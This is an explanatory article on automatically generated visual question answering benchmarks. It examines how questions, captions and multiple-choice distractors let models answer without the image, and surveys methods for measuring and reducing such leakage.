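# Automatically generated visual question answering benchmarks: testing whether the questions need the image

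## What it means for a visual question to need its image

In visual question answering, a computer program receives a picture and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to give the answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the free-form version of the task and published one of the first large datasets for it, with 614,163 questions that crowd workers wrote about 204,721 photographs. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, now do the task best. In most of them, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors, and a large language model processes those vectors along with the words of the question. The language model also uses what it learned from text, much of which is relevant to the questions people ask about pictures.

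Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. If the model writes its answer freely, the scorer has to decide whether, for example, "off-white" matches "white". The 2015 dataset handles this with ten human answers per question, giving full marks to any answer that at least three people gave. Multiple choice avoids the problem because the model picks from several listed options, only one of which is right. The wrong options are called distractors, and the model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. A model that guesses at random still scores 25% on average when there are four options.

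People wrote the questions for most of the early datasets. Models now write many benchmark questions, mainly because they are cheap and fast. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, built a pipeline that gathers recent pictures and has models write questions for them in the style of an older benchmark, MMBench. It produced about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for roughly $30. They estimate that a hand-made set of that size would cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars and take one to two months. The speed also lets a benchmark's makers replace its pictures before they end up in training data. Other makers use models to build larger sets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, assembled 148,654 questions on 9,985 pathology slides, and a language model had written many of the questions from pathologists' reports.

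An automatically generated benchmark is a test set whose questions, answers or options come mainly from a model or a program. People who checked samples of MMBench-Live found 96.06% of the answers correct. That is a good result for the answer key, but it doesn't show whether anyone needs the image to answer the questions.

### Necessity, sufficiency and use

Saying that a benchmark "tests vision" conflates three claims: that no one can answer its questions without the images (necessity), that the images are enough to answer them (sufficiency), and that a given model used the images when it answered (use). Necessity and sufficiency are properties of the question, while use describes what one model did on one occasion.

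Q stands for the question with its options, I for the image and A for the answer. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the image matters only if the answer still varies once the question is known, P(A|Q). Variety in the answers across the whole dataset, P(A), is not enough. Necessity means that P(A|Q) is spread over several answers, and sufficiency means that P(A|Q,I) is concentrated on one.

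P(A|Q) depends on what the answerer already knows. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), an early study on a small dataset of indoor scenes, people who answered without seeing the pictures were right 7.86% of the time. A model trained on the dataset's questions and answers, also without pictures, reached 17.15%. Current models also differ in which questions they can answer without images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models answered 4,751 questions with the images removed, and at least one model was right on 2,190 of them, or 46%. Leaving out one model lowers that figure to between 38% and just under 46%, depending on the model. The percentage of a benchmark found to need no image therefore depends partly on which people or models were tested.

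An image can be necessary to answer a question without being sufficient. The 2015 dataset includes "How many calories are in this pizza?", which no photograph can settle. The problem is less obvious in pathology, where a report describes the whole specimen but a slide shows only one section of it, so even a perfect reader of slides would sometimes disagree with the answer key. Such questions look image-dependent if the only check is that models fail without the image. Sufficiency must also be judged for the image and text together. *GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message praising a tidy bedroom next to a photo of a messy one, where the sarcasm is clear only when the two are combined.

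A model may not use the image even when the question needs it. Zhang and colleagues asked 17 models whether lymph-node slides showed metastasis, giving them in turn a blank image, the whole slide and the marked lesion. A pathologist would need the slide to answer, but most of the models gave the same predictions all three times. A convincing explanation does not show that a model used the image either. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models visual questions without any images, and over 60% of the time the models described visual details with no sign of doubt. A model may well also use the image on a question it could have answered without it.

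### One photograph, four questions

Take a photograph of green bananas beside a blue kettle.

| Question | Likely answer without the photo | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| What is a kettle used for? | Boiling water | Boiling water |
| What colour is the blue kettle? | Blue | Blue |
| What colour are the bananas? | Yellow | Green |
| Is the kettle to the left or the right of the bananas? | Either, at random | Left |

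The question about the kettle's purpose requires only general knowledge, and the question about its colour contains its own answer. Both are text-answerable, meaning a model can answer them above chance from the question and options alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, found very similar questions in published benchmarks meant to test visual understanding, including "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" For the Nebraska question, they suggest asking for the capital of the area highlighted in the image, which still tests geography but requires the map.

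A question about the color of bananas is harder to classify. If the bananas in the photo aren't yellow, a sensible guesser who can't see them will answer "yellow" and be wrong, so the question counts as needing its image. If the photo shows ripe bananas, the same guess is right and the question counts as answerable from text alone, although a careful person would still want to look. Classifying such questions therefore requires the picture and the answer key as well as the wording.

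A small change in wording can also change whether a question needs its image. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on pictures of recoloured everyday objects, such as a blue strawberry. Asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right on 82–84% of the recoloured pictures. Questions such as "What color are most strawberries?" need no picture, but the recoloured pictures lowered the models' accuracy on them to 38–47%, from 84–87% with pictures showing the usual colour.

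A single right answer without the image is weak evidence that a question can be answered from its text alone, because the answer may be a lucky guess. If a question asks which of two places a kettle stands in, only the photograph settles it, but a guess is right half the time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and videos from 522 tasks and gave each task three times to GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it tested. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts, and the paper attributes most of the passes to luck on two-way questions.

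### Blind accuracy, chance level and multimodal gain

Putting a benchmark's questions to a model with the images removed is a blind test, and the share it then answers correctly is its blind accuracy. The chance level is the accuracy to expect from picking options at random: 1/k for a question with k options, averaged over the benchmark where the number of options varies, and in practice zero for free-form answers. Chen and colleagues introduced the multimodal gain, which is the same model's accuracy with the images minus its accuracy without them:

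multimodal gain = accuracy with image − blind accuracy

Suppose a model scores 70% with the images and 45% without them on questions with four options. Its multimodal gain is 25 points, and its blind accuracy is 20 points above the chance level of 25%. The 45% includes lucky guesses, so it isn't the share of questions that are text-answerable. If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, then without images it knows a share s such that s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.45, which makes s about 27%. The same calculation for the score with images gives 60%. These figures are rough because real models also rule out some options and guess among the rest.

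Ratios are more misleading than differences if chance is not subtracted first. The model in the example keeps 45/70, or 64%, of its accuracy without the images, but only 20/45, or 44%, after chance is subtracted from both numbers. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports a real case in which a small model's blind accuracy was 0.83 of its accuracy with images on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Correcting for chance lowered the ratios to 0.27 on BLINK, where most of the blind accuracy was what guessing would produce, and 0.66 on MathVerse.

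The gain is a net figure, so 25 points may mean that, out of every hundred questions, the images corrected the model's answers to 30 and made its answers to 5 others wrong. Zhang and colleagues also object that the gain ignores headroom, since a model with a blind accuracy of 90% can gain 10 points at most. Dividing the gain by the room left above the blind score (25/55, or 45%, in the example) fixes this but overrates models that remain inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the result by the accuracy with images (70%), which gives 0.32.

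Refusals can also distort the gain. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, scored 57.1% on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, with a gain of 43.6 points from seeing the images. Its accuracy without them was therefore 13.5%, well below the chance level of 24.6%, most likely because the model declined to answer many questions when it had no image. About 11 points of the gain come from that shortfall.

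### Text-answerable is not the same as contaminated

A model can also answer a question without the image because the question was in its training data. Training-data contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or images in that data. It is distinct from text-answerability, since a contaminated question may still need its image for anyone who has not seen the answer key, and a question that can be answered from its text alone may be new to the model.

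To separate the two, Chen and colleagues compared a vision-language model's blind accuracy with that of its underlying language model before any training on images. They called the excess multimodal leakage, and set it to zero where there was none. Their most dramatic case is Sphinx-X-MoE on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects. It scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without, while its underlying language model scored 25.7%. The leakage is thus 17.9 points, but this figure is only suggestive. With two worked examples in the prompt, which reduced refusals, the same language model reached 35.1%, which would halve the leakage. Training on picture questions also teaches a model how such questions usually go, which could raise its blind accuracy even if it never sees the test items.

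Other checks test whether a model is familiar with a question's exact wording. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), models had to pick the original question from among paraphrases, and the results suggested negligible contamination. Liu and colleagues compared a model's confidence on original and reworded questions, and found a smaller difference on their fresh benchmark than on the older MMBench (an effect size of 0.059 against 0.097). Fresh pictures are a sensible defence against contamination, but they don't prevent questions that can be answered without the image.

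Whether it is a flaw that prior knowledge helps answer the questions depends on what the benchmark is for. A text-only model answered 41% of the four-option pathology questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues decline to call this contamination, because pathologists also combine the evidence on a slide with how common each diagnosis is. They measure the effect of this prior knowledge but don't remove it. That is defensible for a test of diagnosis, as long as nobody reports the raw accuracy as a measure of skill in reading slides.

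### Early findings on language priors

Visual question answering has had this problem from the start. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues told their crowd workers to write questions that required the image, to stump an imaginary "smart robot". They then trained a network on the questions and answers alone. It scored 50.39% on free-form answers, against 57.75% for the version that also received the image and 29.66% for answering "yes" every time. People scored 40.81% without the images and 83.30% with them. Seeing the image therefore raised people's scores by about 42 points but the model's by only about 7, so the instruction had not been enough to make the questions depend on the image.

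Goyal and colleagues showed that much of the blind score came from answers that could be guessed from the wording of the question. In that dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further gave 87% accuracy. Part of the reason is that the question writers could see the image, and people ask whether there is a clock tower when they can see one. Regularities that let a model predict the answer from the question became known as language priors. To counter them, Goyal and colleagues paired each question, where they could, with a second, similar image that gave a different answer. The accuracy of a question-only model trained on the old data fell from 48.21% on the old set to 41.40% on the new one. For some questions the workers found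 no suitable second image; they struggled, for example, to find a banana that was not yellow.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) kept the same questions but changed the split between training and test data. It grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test, so that "tennis" might be the dominant answer to sport questions in training and "skiing" in the test. The accuracy of a question-only model dropped from 48.23% to 20.16%. MCB, which uses the images and had won the 2016 challenge on the dataset, dropped from 60.97% to 34.39%, and two other models changed places in the ranking. This is a harsher test than removing a prior, because what the model learned in training now points to the wrong answer. The drop is therefore better evidence of how much the models relied on answer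 patterns in their training set than of how many questions need an image.

Those models had learned their priors from the dataset's own training half. Current models learn theirs from most of the written web, so re-sorting one dataset cannot remove them. The leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without any images.

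## How model-written questions become answerable without the image

Unlike crowd workers, models often write questions about a photograph without access to it. In many pipelines, the model works from a caption, a list of labelled objects or another model's description, and the builder attaches the picture afterwards. The questions can only cover what is in this material, and some of the material ends up in their wording.

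*MMGist* (2026) reports that a question can be answered without the image when its wording or options reveal the answer, or when general knowledge is enough, as in the earlier questions about the kettle. Automatic generation can add another cause, because a model that writes thousands of questions tends to reuse the same scenes and answers, and other models trained on similar text are likely to guess those answers.

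### Captions that people wrote

*Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (Ren, Kiros and Zemel, 2015) introduced COCO-QA, an early automatically generated benchmark with 117,684 questions. A program parsed human-written captions of photographs in the COCO collection, chose one word in each as the answer, replaced it with a question word and moved the question word to the front of the sentence. "A man is riding a horse" became "What is the man riding?", with "horse" as the answer.

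The program also changed "a man" to "the man". The caption states that a man is riding something, and the question presupposes it, so a reader without the photograph only has to choose among the things men ride. Questions made this way keep most of the caption and leave out only the answer. Ren and colleagues found, for example, that a model without images could guess that the objects around a dining table were chairs.

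The only precaution was to reject answers that came up too often or too rarely. This cut the most common answer's share of the test set from 24.98% to 7.30%. A model trained on the questions alone still scored 37.52%, against 57.84% for the best model with images. On counting questions, answering "two" every time scored 36.06%, and the best scores were 45.34% without images and 47.66% with them, so the images hardly helped. Rejecting common answers evens out the overall distribution of answers, P(A), but the distribution for a given question, P(A|Q), can still be concentrated on a few answers. Some of the accuracy without images may also have come from memorization, since 18.70% of the test questions appeared in the training data with the same answer.

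The rules also produced clumsy questions. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) quotes one that begins "What does an intersection show on one side and two double-decker buses". It also criticises COCO-QA for having only four kinds of question (about objects, numbers, colours and locations), all limited to what the captions describe.

Language models later made such questions fluent. Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues (2022) used one to produce millions of questions, mainly as training data, in *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions*. Their method, VQ2A, parsed each caption to find possible answers, and a language model wrote a question for each one. A second model then answered the question from the caption, and they discarded the question if the two answers differed too much. From the caption "two bears are laying down on the ice", they kept "How many bears are laying on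 the ice?" (two) and "What are the two animals laying on the ice?" (bears). They dropped "Are the bears sleeping?" because the intended answer was "no" and the second model answered "yes".

This filter removes many false answers, but nearly all the questions it keeps are ones a text-only model can answer from the caption. Lee, Scialom and colleagues (2021) used the same filter in *QACE* and stated the assumption behind it, that if a caption and an image share the same information, a question about it should get a similar answer from either. That suited their purpose of grading captions, but in a benchmark it means that a good caption can replace the image.

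A question that can be answered from a caption may not be answerable from its own text alone. "How many bears are laying on the ice?" requires either the photograph or its caption. "Two bears are laying down on what?" is much easier to guess without either, yet it passed the same filter with a perfect score. The filter could not distinguish the two cases because it always included the caption.

The caption also limits how accurate the answer key can be. When Changpinyo and colleagues checked samples against the images, 87.3% of the questions from COCO's careful captions had a justified answer, but only 66.0% of those from text that accompanied images on the web did. Captions also seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so to get questions with the answer "zero", they had to take counting questions from the captions of other pictures. In a sample of 200 of these questions, about 4.5%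 had a different answer.

### Object labels and templates

A model can also write questions starting from annotations that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, instead of a caption. In *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4-Turbo such lists for 4,500 photographs, along with captions and short machine-written notes on individual objects, but not the photographs themselves. It wrote 41,843 questions with five options each, the last always "None of the above".

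The model was told that every question should be unanswerable without the image. It was also told to describe things clearly, because the person answering would see only the question and the picture. These two instructions can conflict. If a picture shows several men, the model has to say which one it means, and "the man on the surfboard" gives away more about the picture than "the man".

Four members of the team then compared every question with its photograph. They deleted 45.44% of the questions and changed another 10.82%. They required the photograph to determine the answer, exactly one option to be right, and the question to be clear. These criteria check whether the photograph is enough to answer the question, but a question can meet them all even when its right answer is also the obvious guess without the photograph.

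A later experiment suggests that many such questions remained. Tong and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, and 20 open models still chose the answer in the key 27.58% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The models chose "None of the above" for 54.14% of the questions, although it was right for only 14.57%. When they chose one of the other four options, the published averages imply that they were right about 41% of the time, nearly twice the rate for random choice. Some of that advantage may come from the options rather than the questions.

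Template wording can give away the answer even when it has nothing to do with the scene. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that mix ordinary questions with unanswerable ones to test whether models notice when a question has no answer. In one of them, MM-UPD, the unanswerable questions were created by removing options or using standard phrases. A small text-only classifier could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, was 99.77% on one part of the benchmark and 100% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The problem is avoidable, since the same kind of classifier reached only 48.05% on the paper's own benchmark.

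### Descriptions that a model wrote

Replacing a human caption with a machine-written description can lead to the same leaks. Some builders also add the description to the question. In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made new versions of existing benchmarks, in one case by adding GPT-4V's description of the image to each question. They ruled out descriptions that solved the question directly, but still classed the new version as easier than the original because the added text helps the model understand the image.

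A description of a similar picture may be enough to answer some questions. Yang and colleagues looked for benchmark images with close matches in large training sets, and had GPT-4 judge whether the matching image's caption gave away the answer to the benchmark question. The highest rate for any combination of benchmark and training set was 33.13%. They treat this as training-data contamination, which it may be, but it also suggests that many of the questions ask about things that any caption of such a scene would mention.

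Showing the writer the image as well doesn't help much if the instructions steer it towards general knowledge. In *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (2026), the writer receives both an image and a description, with instructions to ask questions that require "connecting common knowledge to the scene". Given a picture of a kettle on a lit stove, a writer could follow these instructions by asking what will happen to the water in a kettle on a lit stove. The picture supports the answer, but the question can be answered without it.

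### Describing the picture before it exists

*AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual order by starting with a description, which a vision-language model writes and a text-to-image model draws. The vision-language model then checks the drawing by answering simple questions about it, such as whether there is a wooden chair. Easy images must pass all of these checks, and medium or hard ones must pass 80%. Here too, the model that writes the test question doesn't see the image. It works from the description and a list of any mismatches the checks found.

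Blind accuracy on the first versions of the basic-understanding questions was roughly 40–60%. GPT-4o scored less than 40% on the easy questions and about 60% on the hard ones, so the questions became easier to guess as the pictures became more complicated. One likely reason is that a question about a crowded scene has to repeat more of the description to identify its subject. Bao and colleagues attribute the high blind accuracy to weak wrong options, and it did fall sharply when they replaced some of them. This shows that the options mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the questions' wording contributed.

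The wording of one of their hard questions helps give away the answer. In the description, a Siamese cat is "partially obscured by a sheer, patterned curtain". The question repeats these words and asks where the cat is relative to the curtain and the window. The correct option places the cat behind the curtain, and the repeated words rule out the option that places it in front.

Another question asks how many times longer a breaching blue whale is than a nearby sailboat. The keyed answer, ten, has no apparent source. The description mentions only a "colossal" whale and a "small" boat, and the question writer had no picture to measure. Claude 3 Haiku estimated four to five times from the typical lengths of whales and sailboats. Bao and colleagues fairly present this as reliance on prior knowledge instead of the image, but the question writer had no better basis for its answer. Five reviewers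 found that question and answer matched the image for 95.20% of easy items, 88.13% of medium ones and 84.55% of hard ones.

The model that writes the descriptions also determines which scenes and objects appear in the benchmark. Bao and colleagues noticed that a model asked for spatial scenes may keep describing cities, so they barred the most common words as generation went on. This varies the scenes, but the objects in them can still be typical. Their examples include a ripe yellow banana and a bright yellow sunflower, whose colours anyone would guess without seeing the image.

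### Four sets of questions about the same images

These pipelines differ in their pictures, models and formats, so their scores can't show which input leaks most. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, came closer by keeping the pictures fixed. They took 540 images from 21 published benchmarks, including charts, documents, spatial scenes and visual mathematics, and used the original questions as a reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions for each image. It saw the image every time, but the accompanying text varied:

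- For the *rewritten* questions, it received the source question and had to make it harder.
- For the *sub-question* set, it received several simpler questions about the image, which a model had written in one pass, and merged them into one.
- For the *chat* set, a model produced the simpler questions one at a time in a conversation, and the writer also received the source question and a summary of the conversation.
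- For the *image-only* set, it received no text about the image.

The image-only set differed from the other three in its instructions as well as its lack of text. Its first guideline required direct inspection of the image and forbade hints about the image's contents. The other three sets replaced this guideline with an instruction to build on the supplied questions. Any difference between the image-only set and the others could therefore come from the missing text or from the stricter guideline.

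Singla and colleagues tested eleven models with the images, and all scored lowest on the image-only questions. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the source questions to 58.7% on the chat set, 56.8% on the sub-question set, 45.7% on the rewritten questions and 42.0% on the image-only ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the new questions, fell from 74.3% on the source questions to 35.9% on the image-only ones. Between the same two sets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64.6% to 31.6%, GPT-5 mini from 61.1% to 33.3%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 58.9% to 27.3% and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from 64.8% to 38.4%.

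Most of the smaller open models fell further. InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 50.2% to 15.9%, the two LLaVA-OneVision models from 47.2% and 45.7% to about 13%, Llama 3.2 11B from 39.8% to 15.2%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues summarise the open models' image-only scores as 10–16%, but that range excludes Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 42.0%, the highest of all eleven models.

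They also say that accuracy falls steadily as the writer receives less source text. The rewritten questions don't fit this pattern. Their writer received the source question, yet all eleven models scored lower on them than on the sub-question set, which came from new questions about the image.

### Whether the image-only questions leak less

Singla and colleagues repeated the test on six open models without the images. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 9.4%, depending on the model and the set. The table gives averages over these six models and the share of answers that human reviewers corrected.

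| Questions | Accuracy with image | Blind accuracy | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50.3% | 6.4% | not reported |
| Chat | 38.7% | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Sub-question | 33.2% | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| Rewritten | 24.0% | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Image-only | 18.2% | 3.0% | 42.8% |

Between the source questions and the image-only ones, accuracy with the image fell by 32 points, while blind accuracy fell by only 3.5. Models rarely answered the source questions correctly from the text alone, so losing those correct answers can't explain most of the drop. As a share of accuracy with the image, blind accuracy rose slightly, from 13% to 16%. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is only suggestive, and rely on the test without images. That test supports their claim that these models need the pictures for all five sets, but it gives little reason to think that image-only questions reveal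 much less about their answers than the questions they replaced. The wording could still have helped models in combination with the image, which a blind test wouldn't detect.

A simpler explanation for most of the drop is that the new questions were harder. The instructions asked for "extremely challenging" questions, and on a difficulty scale of 1 to 5, Claude rated the source questions about 2.5 on average and the image-only questions 4.07. The subject matter also changed, with the image-only questions averaging just 1.31 on a five-point scale of similarity to the source question.

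The results on charts and other graphics also suggest that the models differ in skill. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 75.0% of the image-only questions in this category, close to its 77.5–80.8% on the other three new sets. The larger LLaVA-OneVision model answered 2.5% correctly. Without the images, Qwen3.5-9B answered 3.9% of the whole image-only set correctly, so it must have read most of those charts.

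The low blind accuracy is also partly due to the question format. The models had to write their own answers, which another language model compared with the answer key, so the chance level was close to zero. If each question came with three wrong options, a model that knew 6% of the answers would score about 30% by guessing the rest at random. A blind accuracy of 1–9% on free-form questions is therefore not comparable with 40% on multiple-choice ones, and it doesn't show that models would still need the image if the same questions had options.

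Singla and colleagues left the commercial models out of the blind test because of the cost. Those models may well encode more world knowledge than the six small models they tested, so the test probably gives a lower bound on how many of the questions can be answered from the text alone.

### The price of starting from the image alone

The sets differed most clearly in their answer keys. In the image-only set, reviewers corrected 231 of the 540 answers (42.8%) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to its own questions, compared with 11.7–21.9% in the other sets. Singla and colleagues take the corrections as a sign that the questions were difficult. The corrections are also a sign that a model told to write very hard questions will write many that it can't answer itself.

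People have presumably already answered the source questions from the picture, which may be why the chat set needed few corrections. However, the rewritten questions needed almost twice as many, and the sub-question set did well without source questions. Breaking a question into simple steps may matter more than starting from a human-written question.

Singla and colleagues also cite the gains from adding worked examples to the prompt as evidence that the new questions were fair. Average accuracy rose by up to 8.0 points on the rewritten questions, 18.0 on the sub-question set and 18.5 on the chat set. But the examples were the earlier questions about the same image, together with their answers, so the model received written facts about the picture. The gains show that such facts help, not that the picture is enough to answer the questions. Singla and colleagues did not run this experiment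 on the image-only questions, whose fairness is most in doubt.

### Choices for the builder

The main trade-off is between the work of checking answers and the range of questions. At the rates Singla and colleagues found, 1,000 image-only questions would need about 430 corrections, and 1,000 from the sub-question set about 120. If there aren't enough reviewers to check every answer, it makes sense to let the model see the image and work up from simple questions about it. With enough reviewers, image-only writing offers questions that don't just rework an existing benchmark. Using a model that never sees the image is harder to justify now that vision-language models are good enough to write questions from it.

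Captions can still be useful for checking. *MoGround* (2026) gives the question writer an image and its caption, then has a model answer each question from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. It keeps only questions whose three answers fit the pattern expected of a question that depends on a single source. The model has to pick one of four options even when the caption doesn't contain the answer, so it will still answer about a quarter of the questions that need the image correctly from the caption alone, and the builder may discard these good questions. Repeating the caption-only run would reduce this loss.

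Instructions to avoid leaks are easy to add, but they are likely to fail fairly often. It helps to mark objects on the image with numbers or coloured boxes, so that a question such as "What is the animal in the red box doing?" can identify an object without describing it or the scene around it.

Only builders who generate their own images can choose the answer at random before making the image, so that the bananas are green as often as they are yellow. They then have to check that the image shows the chosen answer, because text-to-image models may well make the bananas yellow anyway.

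The builder should store each question with everything the model was given to write it. If a blind test later finds a cluster of guessable questions, the builder can check whether they came from the same caption source, template or instruction, and fix the cause instead of deleting the questions one by one.

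## Writing wrong options that do not give away the right one

Options can make a question guessable even when its wording reveals nothing. For example, someone who can't see the photograph can't know what a kettle is standing on, but can easily guess if the options are a tea towel, a cloud, a violin and the sea. Models now write the wrong options for many benchmarks, including some whose questions and answers people wrote, so builders have to test the options separately from the questions.

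### How options reveal the answer

The right answer usually comes from a caption, a report or an expert and keeps some of that source's detail. A model then invents the wrong options from general knowledge, and they come out shorter and vaguer. In *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) used a standard prompt to turn biologists' questions and answers about microscope images into multiple-choice questions. The wrong options were on average 46% as long as the right one. Three leading models of the time scored 82–88% on these questions without the images.

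Here are two sets of options for the question "What is the kettle standing on?" The right answer is B in both.

| | Revealing options | Repaired options |
|---|---|---|
| A | A shelf | A cork mat on a tiled worktop |
| B | A tea towel on a wooden worktop | A tea towel on a wooden worktop |
| C | The sea | A cork mat on a wooden worktop |
| D | A chair | A tea towel on a tiled worktop |

In the first set, B is the longest option and the only one with any detail, and C is absurd. In the second set, every option has seven words and every detail appears twice. Repeating the details equally matters because if a writer makes each wrong option by changing one detail of the right answer, the right answer shares the most details with the others, and a guesser can find it by picking the most frequent details. Even in the repaired set, a model that recognises only the worktop can rule out two options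 and guess between the rest.

Differences in style are harder to see. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models only the options from text benchmarks, and the models still beat always choosing the most common answer position in 11 of 12 cases. Accuracy was highest on HellaSwag, the only one of the benchmarks where people wrote the answers and a model wrote the distractors. The paper recommends producing answers and distractors in the same way. Using one model for all the distractors adds another clue, because a model trained on enough examples can learn that generator's patterns and avoid any option that has them.

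Adding more options lowers the chance level without removing these clues. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) presents a harder version of the college-level test MMMU, with up to ten options per question, and concludes that the extra options make guessing less likely. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose among the options without the question or the image, and it reached 51% on MMMU-Pro. That figure may be too high because they pooled the benchmark's two formats, which contain the same questions, so a random split could put one copy of a question in the training data and the other in the test data.

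Their results on text benchmarks don't have this problem and support the same conclusion. MMLU has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro has ten, with the extra ones generated by GPT-4-Turbo. The trained model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for chance as in the earlier calculation, this means it could identify about 19% of the answers in MMLU and 34% in MMLU-Pro.

### Cheap checks on the options

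The most direct check is to give a model the options alone and see whether it beats chance. A low score is weak evidence that the options don't give away the answer, because a model often needs training to find the pattern. The model that scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training had scored 23% before.

A model can score well from the options alone in more than one way. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* has models guess the missing question after answering, and another model judges whether the guess is right. *BenchMarker* treats inferring the question as harmless, which is reasonable for a test of knowledge. In a visual benchmark, neither route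 uses the image, but the distinction still helps show whether to repair the options, as in the first case, or probably the question itself, as in the second.

A variant keeps the image and removes only the question. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, used it while building a benchmark of Polish language and culture with questions written by people. They reviewed multiple-choice questions that models solved more than about 60% of the time without the question text, then replaced distractors, added options or removed the options. On the finished test, six strong configurations still scored 39.5–56.0% on multiple choice without the question, compared with 4–29% without the image. The image mattered, but models could often answer by choosing the option that matched it. For example, if only one of four listed objects is in the photograph, a model can pick it without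 reading the question. Choosing distractors from other things in the same photograph would prevent this.

The average ratio of the right answer's length to that of the wrong options may look fine even if the right answer is much longer in half the questions and much shorter in the other half. A better test is to score two simple rules, always choosing the longest option and always choosing the shortest, and compare each with chance. Similar rules can choose the option with the most numbers, the only proper name or the most words in common with the question.

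Position is the easiest clue to remove. The builder can shuffle the options with a fixed random seed and count how often each letter is correct. Shuffling does not stop a model from favouring the first option, so Kołos and colleagues also rotate the order during scoring and give credit only if the model is right in every rotation. With four options, random guessing is then expected to score about 0.4% instead of 25%, so the results aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy. Neither shuffling nor rotation removes clues in the text, such as the length of an option.

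### SUREON: building the options from real answers

*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) combined most of the known remedies in one pipeline. The benchmark uses surgical video, but its treatment of options would also work for still images. GPT-5 searched transcripts of 3,148 narrated surgical lectures for moments when the surgeon describes something on screen, wrote questions about them and checked the results against the transcripts. This produced 198,248 questions for about $20,000.

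The first distractors were poor. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, answered 57.7% of the four-option questions correctly without the video, and 81.8% after training on the text of such questions.

The second stage therefore rewrote the distractors. For each question, the pipeline retrieved up to 100 right answers to other questions of the same type, favouring similar operations. Three language models (MedGemma, Llama and Qwen) received these as examples of style, along with the question, its answer and the transcript. Each wrote six wrong options, and the pipeline drew the final set at random from the 18, making sure that they did not all come from one model. Perez and colleagues compared several versions of this method, using three distractors and no video:

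| Source of the wrong options | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on text |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| Right answers to other questions | 55.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama, no examples | 48.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama, with examples | 40.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen, with examples | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| All three models, with examples | 40.1% | 78.9% |

The examples made the answers harder for a model without training to guess, but the trained model could still recognise Llama's options. A builder who checked only the first column would have thought Llama's options were among the best. Mixing three generators was much better than using Llama alone, but the trained model did about equally well on the mixture and on Qwen's options. With six distractors, it did slightly worse on the mixture (72.5% against 73.2%). Most of the benefit of mixing may therefore come from avoiding a bad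 generator.

Using the right answers to other questions as wrong options gave the lowest accuracy after training, presumably because all the options then have the same style. A guesser can still rule out an answer about the gallbladder when the question is about the colon. The video benchmark KAIROS reduces this mismatch in topic by taking its wrong options from other moments of the same video.

### Filtering, resampling and review

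Even with the better options, a trained model answered 72.5% of the seven-option questions correctly without the video. The third stage therefore discarded every question that at least one of several guessers answered correctly in three or more of five attempts. Some of the guessers had been trained on the benchmark's text. This left 37.8% of the eligible training questions. The remaining set of about 76,000 items also includes 14,926 summarising tasks, which have no options and were not filtered.

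For the test questions, Perez and colleagues trained a stronger guesser and ran it on each question with up to 32 different draws from the 18 distractors. They kept the first draw on which it failed, and dropped the question if it never failed. This search can succeed by luck. If a guesser answers a question correctly with 90% of the possible option sets, and the draws are independent, there is a 97% chance that it fails on at least one of 32 draws.

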